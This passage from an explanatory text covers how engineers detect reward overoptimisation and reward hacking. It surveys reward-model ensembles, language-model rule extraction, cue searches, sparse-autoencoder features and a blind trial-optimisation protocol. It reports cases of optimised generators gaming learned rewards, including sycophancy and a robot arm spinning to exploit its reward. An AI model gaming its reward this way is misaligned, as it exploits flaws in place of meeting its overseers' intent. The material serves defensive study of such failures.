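Retraining also produces several reward models that fit the same judgments, called an *ensemble*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used ensembles to make optimisation more cautious. Each output was scored by the lowest score any member gave it, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between members. A much larger reward model stood in for the evaluator. Both rules almost eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-N sampling, even with 25% label noise, and reduced it under reinforcement learning.

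*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2024) found that reward models with similar held-out accuracy could give very different scores once optimisation had changed the outputs. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because every member made the same mistake.

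Both studies used full-sized reward models, and their method does not carry over directly to a linear head. With a ridge penalty the loss has a single minimum, so every random seed produces the same head. Fitting heads to different subsets of the labels makes their scores differ somewhat, but every head still gives zero weight to directions in which no pair differed. Penalising each head's distance from its own random starting weights, instead of from zero, solves this problem. Each head then keeps its starting weights in those directions, so the heads score unfamiliar outputs differently.

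Using several embeddings is more promising. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the same recipe produced one head whose scores fell with response length and another whose scores rose with it. Anyone comparing the answers each head scored highest would soon have noticed the difference in length. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concludes, partly from controlled training runs, that a reward model inherits biases from its base model. Ensemble members built on the same base can therefore share a cue that a different base would not have.

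Reward models built on different base models can still share a bias. Fein and colleagues compared three reward models that had different base models but the same training pipeline, and all three penalised verbose correct answers. That bias more likely came from the shared training, and combining the three in an ensemble would not have exposed it through disagreement.

With 300 labels, an engineer could fit one head on each of three embeddings from different developers and score a few thousand new pairs with all three heads. The evaluator would then judge only the 30 pairs on which the heads disagree most. These disagreements are useful because they identify specific pairs of outputs to examine, and the evaluator's judgments of those pairs also serve as new labels.

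Agreement between heads is much weaker evidence, because if the preferred pictures in the feedback set tended to contain snow, every head that can detect snow will reward it. Networks that also learn their own features vary more from run to run. In the grid-world experiment with the glass of water, some runs learned the goal and others learned the cue, so comparing runs would probably have exposed the cue.

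### Having a language model describe the cues

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used feedback sets about as small as the ones considered here. Its method shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program merges similar rules. The language model then applies each remaining rule to all the pairs, and the program keeps the rules that apply to at least 10% of the pairs and agree with the labels more often than they disagree. The method validates the final list by having a language-model judge use it to predict labels.

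Given 30 invented pairs based on three arbitrary rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs, the method often recovered rules close to the originals. Findeis and colleagues then reversed every label in a set of human judgments of chatbot answers. GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of the reversed labels in a test set of 65 pairs, and with 66% when given a list of rules derived from 65 other pairs. With 324 pairs for deriving the rules and 324 for testing, agreement was 34% without the list and 61% with it, so five times as many labels brought no clear benefit. Reversing every label is a large change, however, and success here doesn't mean that the method would detect a faint cue.

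The rules describe the labels, but a reward fitted to those labels may rely on something else. *RewardExplainer* (2026) therefore starts from the scores. It generated explanations for 50 pairs that a 7-billion-parameter reward model had scored, filtered the explanations with counterfactual edits, and arrived at six suspected cues, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. This search needed no human preference labels. Fine-tuning on data built from the suspected cues improved three reward models on two tests of bias, which suggests that at least some of the suspicions were right.

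In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and writes yes-or-no tests in code, such as whether a text has more than three bullet points. A program runs each test on 5,000 examples. The method keeps a cue if it is clearly associated with a label when tested on 70% of the examples and again on the remaining 30%. Finally, one language model edits the cue out of some examples, another checks that the correct label still applies, and the program measures how much the trained classifier's predictions change.

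On a dataset of sentence pairs, this process cut 625 candidate cues to ten. One classifier relied on nine of them and another on six. The cue most strongly associated with a label had no detectable effect on either classifier, although that test had just 27 usable edits. On film reviews, the search found strong associations between words and sentiment, but removing the words hardly changed the predictions. An association between a cue and the labels therefore doesn't establish that a trained model relies on the cue until the model itself is tested.

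Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the edits, on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of good and bad chatbot answers. In one part, answers of more than 300 words tended to be bad. In the safety part, answers with apologies tended to be good. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed the search's tests. The search did not use a reward model, so these are properties of the benchmark.

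With 300 labels split 70/30 and about as many distinct candidates as in the sentence-pair search, a cue that agreed with 70% of the labels would nearly always pass both stages, but one that agreed with 60% would pass only about one time in nine. The engineer can find weaker cues by using the reward model to label 5,000 new pairs. A cue that agreed with 55% of those labels would then nearly always pass, provided the two outputs in each pair differed in it. One full run on sentence pairs, including the edits, cost about $10 in language-model fees. The main limit is that a line of code has to be able to detect the cue, which rules out most differences of tone.

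### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* can pick up less tangible properties. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding h as a list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)
ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error of the rebuilt embedding plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers in z. The penalty keeps all but a few of these numbers at zero for any given text, so each number often comes to stand for one recognisable property. A language model can describe that property after reading texts for which the number is above zero.

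*SparseRM* (2025) fits a reward head on such features. In a truthfulness task, the ten most prominent features included "WRONG, untrue remarks" but also "Concluding or summarizing statements", which an evaluator judging truthfulness may not want to reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a similar design in which GPT-4o names the features and the researchers sort them by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preference. An evaluator can read such a list and object to particular features.

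*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether these features reveal a reward model's mistakes. The researchers took 2,312 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and altered answers, without changing their substance, until a reward model's preference reversed. In one version, GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score. They then trained a classifier on 70% of the data to tell the altered pairs from the originals. It was right 92–95% of the time with autoencoder features, depending on the reward model, but only 51–56% of the time with ordinary activations.

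Part of that advantage may come from averaging after the autoencoder had processed every token, while the other classifier received activations that were already averages. The researchers also chose the alterations themselves, so the classifier learned to recognise known kinds of failure.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, ran a more open-ended search on seven preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. About four features were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature after comparing five pairs in which that feature was strongly active. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the description better. The researchers dropped any description that did not clearly match the feature. They needed labels only for the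 last step, when they regressed people's choices on the features, controlling for length.

The table shows some of what they found. The last column is the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points. LMArena is a public site where users vote between chatbots.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
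| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Sustainability is a good example of a cue that nobody would have listed. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that it was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward trained on these labels could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is the topic.

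The dislike of refusals clearly affected a trained reward model. In most of the pairs behind it, one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 clearest cases, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%).

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons some annotators had written. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. Across datasets, the features captured about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. The other third is undescribed and may contain further cues. Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the features with several embeddings because many features came out as near duplicates.

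For a small feedback set, the generator can supply the unlabelled pairs that the autoencoder needs, but the number of labels still limits the last step. If four of 32 features are active in a typical pair, each is active in only about 38 of 300 labelled pairs, so only very strong cues would stand out. Regressing the reward's scores on the features, over thousands of new pairs, avoids this limit. It shows which features the reward responds to, and the evaluator can then say which of them are unwelcome.

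### Trial optimisation

The searches described so far can all miss a cue that matters only in extreme outputs. In *trial optimisation*, an engineer freezes the reward, runs best-of-N with increasing N, and asks the evaluator to compare the top-scoring outputs with ordinary ones without telling them which is which. This requires new judgments, but they cover outputs that optimisation would favour.

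The following protocol is an illustration, and its sample sizes come from simple power calculations.

1. Take 60 prompts that are not in the feedback set and generate 1,024 candidates for each.
2. For each prompt, pick the highest-scoring of the first 16 candidates, of the first 128, and of all 1,024.
3. Show the evaluator each pick beside a fresh random candidate for the same prompt. Randomise the order and the sides, and repeat 20 of the 180 comparisons to measure consistency.
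4. Afterwards, put the 60 picks from the largest N on one screen beside 60 random candidates, and ask what the picks share that the evaluator never wanted.
5. Test anything the evaluator names with counterfactual pairs.

At five seconds a comparison, the 200 judgments take about 17 minutes. Judging long texts could take a day. A slow image generator may take too long to produce 61,440 candidates, but a smaller N is still enough to find the more common problems.

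Take the reward from an earlier section that slightly favours blueness, with one picture in 1,000 all blue and badly composed. An evaluator who judges composition without error would produce these results on average:

| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence | Picks that are all blue | Picks that beat a random picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2% | 92% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 12% | 87% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 64% | 36% |

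If the evaluator gets a fifth of the judgments wrong, the win rate falls from about 75% at N = 16 to 41% at N = 1,024. A trial with 60 comparisons at each level would detect that drop as statistically significant about 98% of the time, but it would detect a drop from 75% to 65% only about a fifth of the time.

The win rate also misses cues that the evaluator doesn't mind, such as snow. If 42 of the 60 picks have snow and only 18 of the random candidates do, the screen in step 4 should make the cue obvious. A cue that sways the evaluator, such as a confident tone, is harder to catch because it raises the win rate, so the evaluator needs time to check facts.

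The new judgments are valuable training labels because they cover outputs that the original feedback set lacked. But a reward model trained on them needs another trial with new prompts, because relabelling may not be enough, as it wasn't for the robot that Tien and colleagues studied.

### Whether a trial predicts later reward hacking

Indirect evidence suggests that a trial can predict some later problems. In Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, a check on the reward's scores predicted which prompts would elicit more sycophancy from another generator under best-of-N.

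Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N, which only selects among outputs that the generator already produces. If all-blue pictures were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the trial's 61,440 candidates would have only about a 6% chance of including one. Yet with β = 0.5, about 13% of the ideal tuned generator's pictures would be all blue. A real training run might never produce such a picture, or it might reach one gradually through slightly bluer ones. Training probably reached the spinning robot arm gradually too, since random actions rarely make an arm spin that fast.

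The amount of optimisation is also hard to match between the two methods. Gao and colleagues optimised against the same rewards with both methods and found that the true reward followed a different curve in each. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence to reach a similar point, so a trial that goes well up to 5.9 nats doesn't establish that tuning is safe up to 5.9 nats. The average learned reward is probably a better guide. If the picks stopped winning once their scores passed a certain level, tuning should stop well before the generator's average score reaches that level.

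A more direct check is to repeat the blind comparison during tuning, with outputs from the tuned generator beside outputs from the original. For images, 60 comparisons take about five minutes, so an evaluator could do them each time the average reward rises by a set amount. If the learned reward keeps rising while the tuned generator wins less often than before, the engineer can go back to the last version the evaluator preferred.
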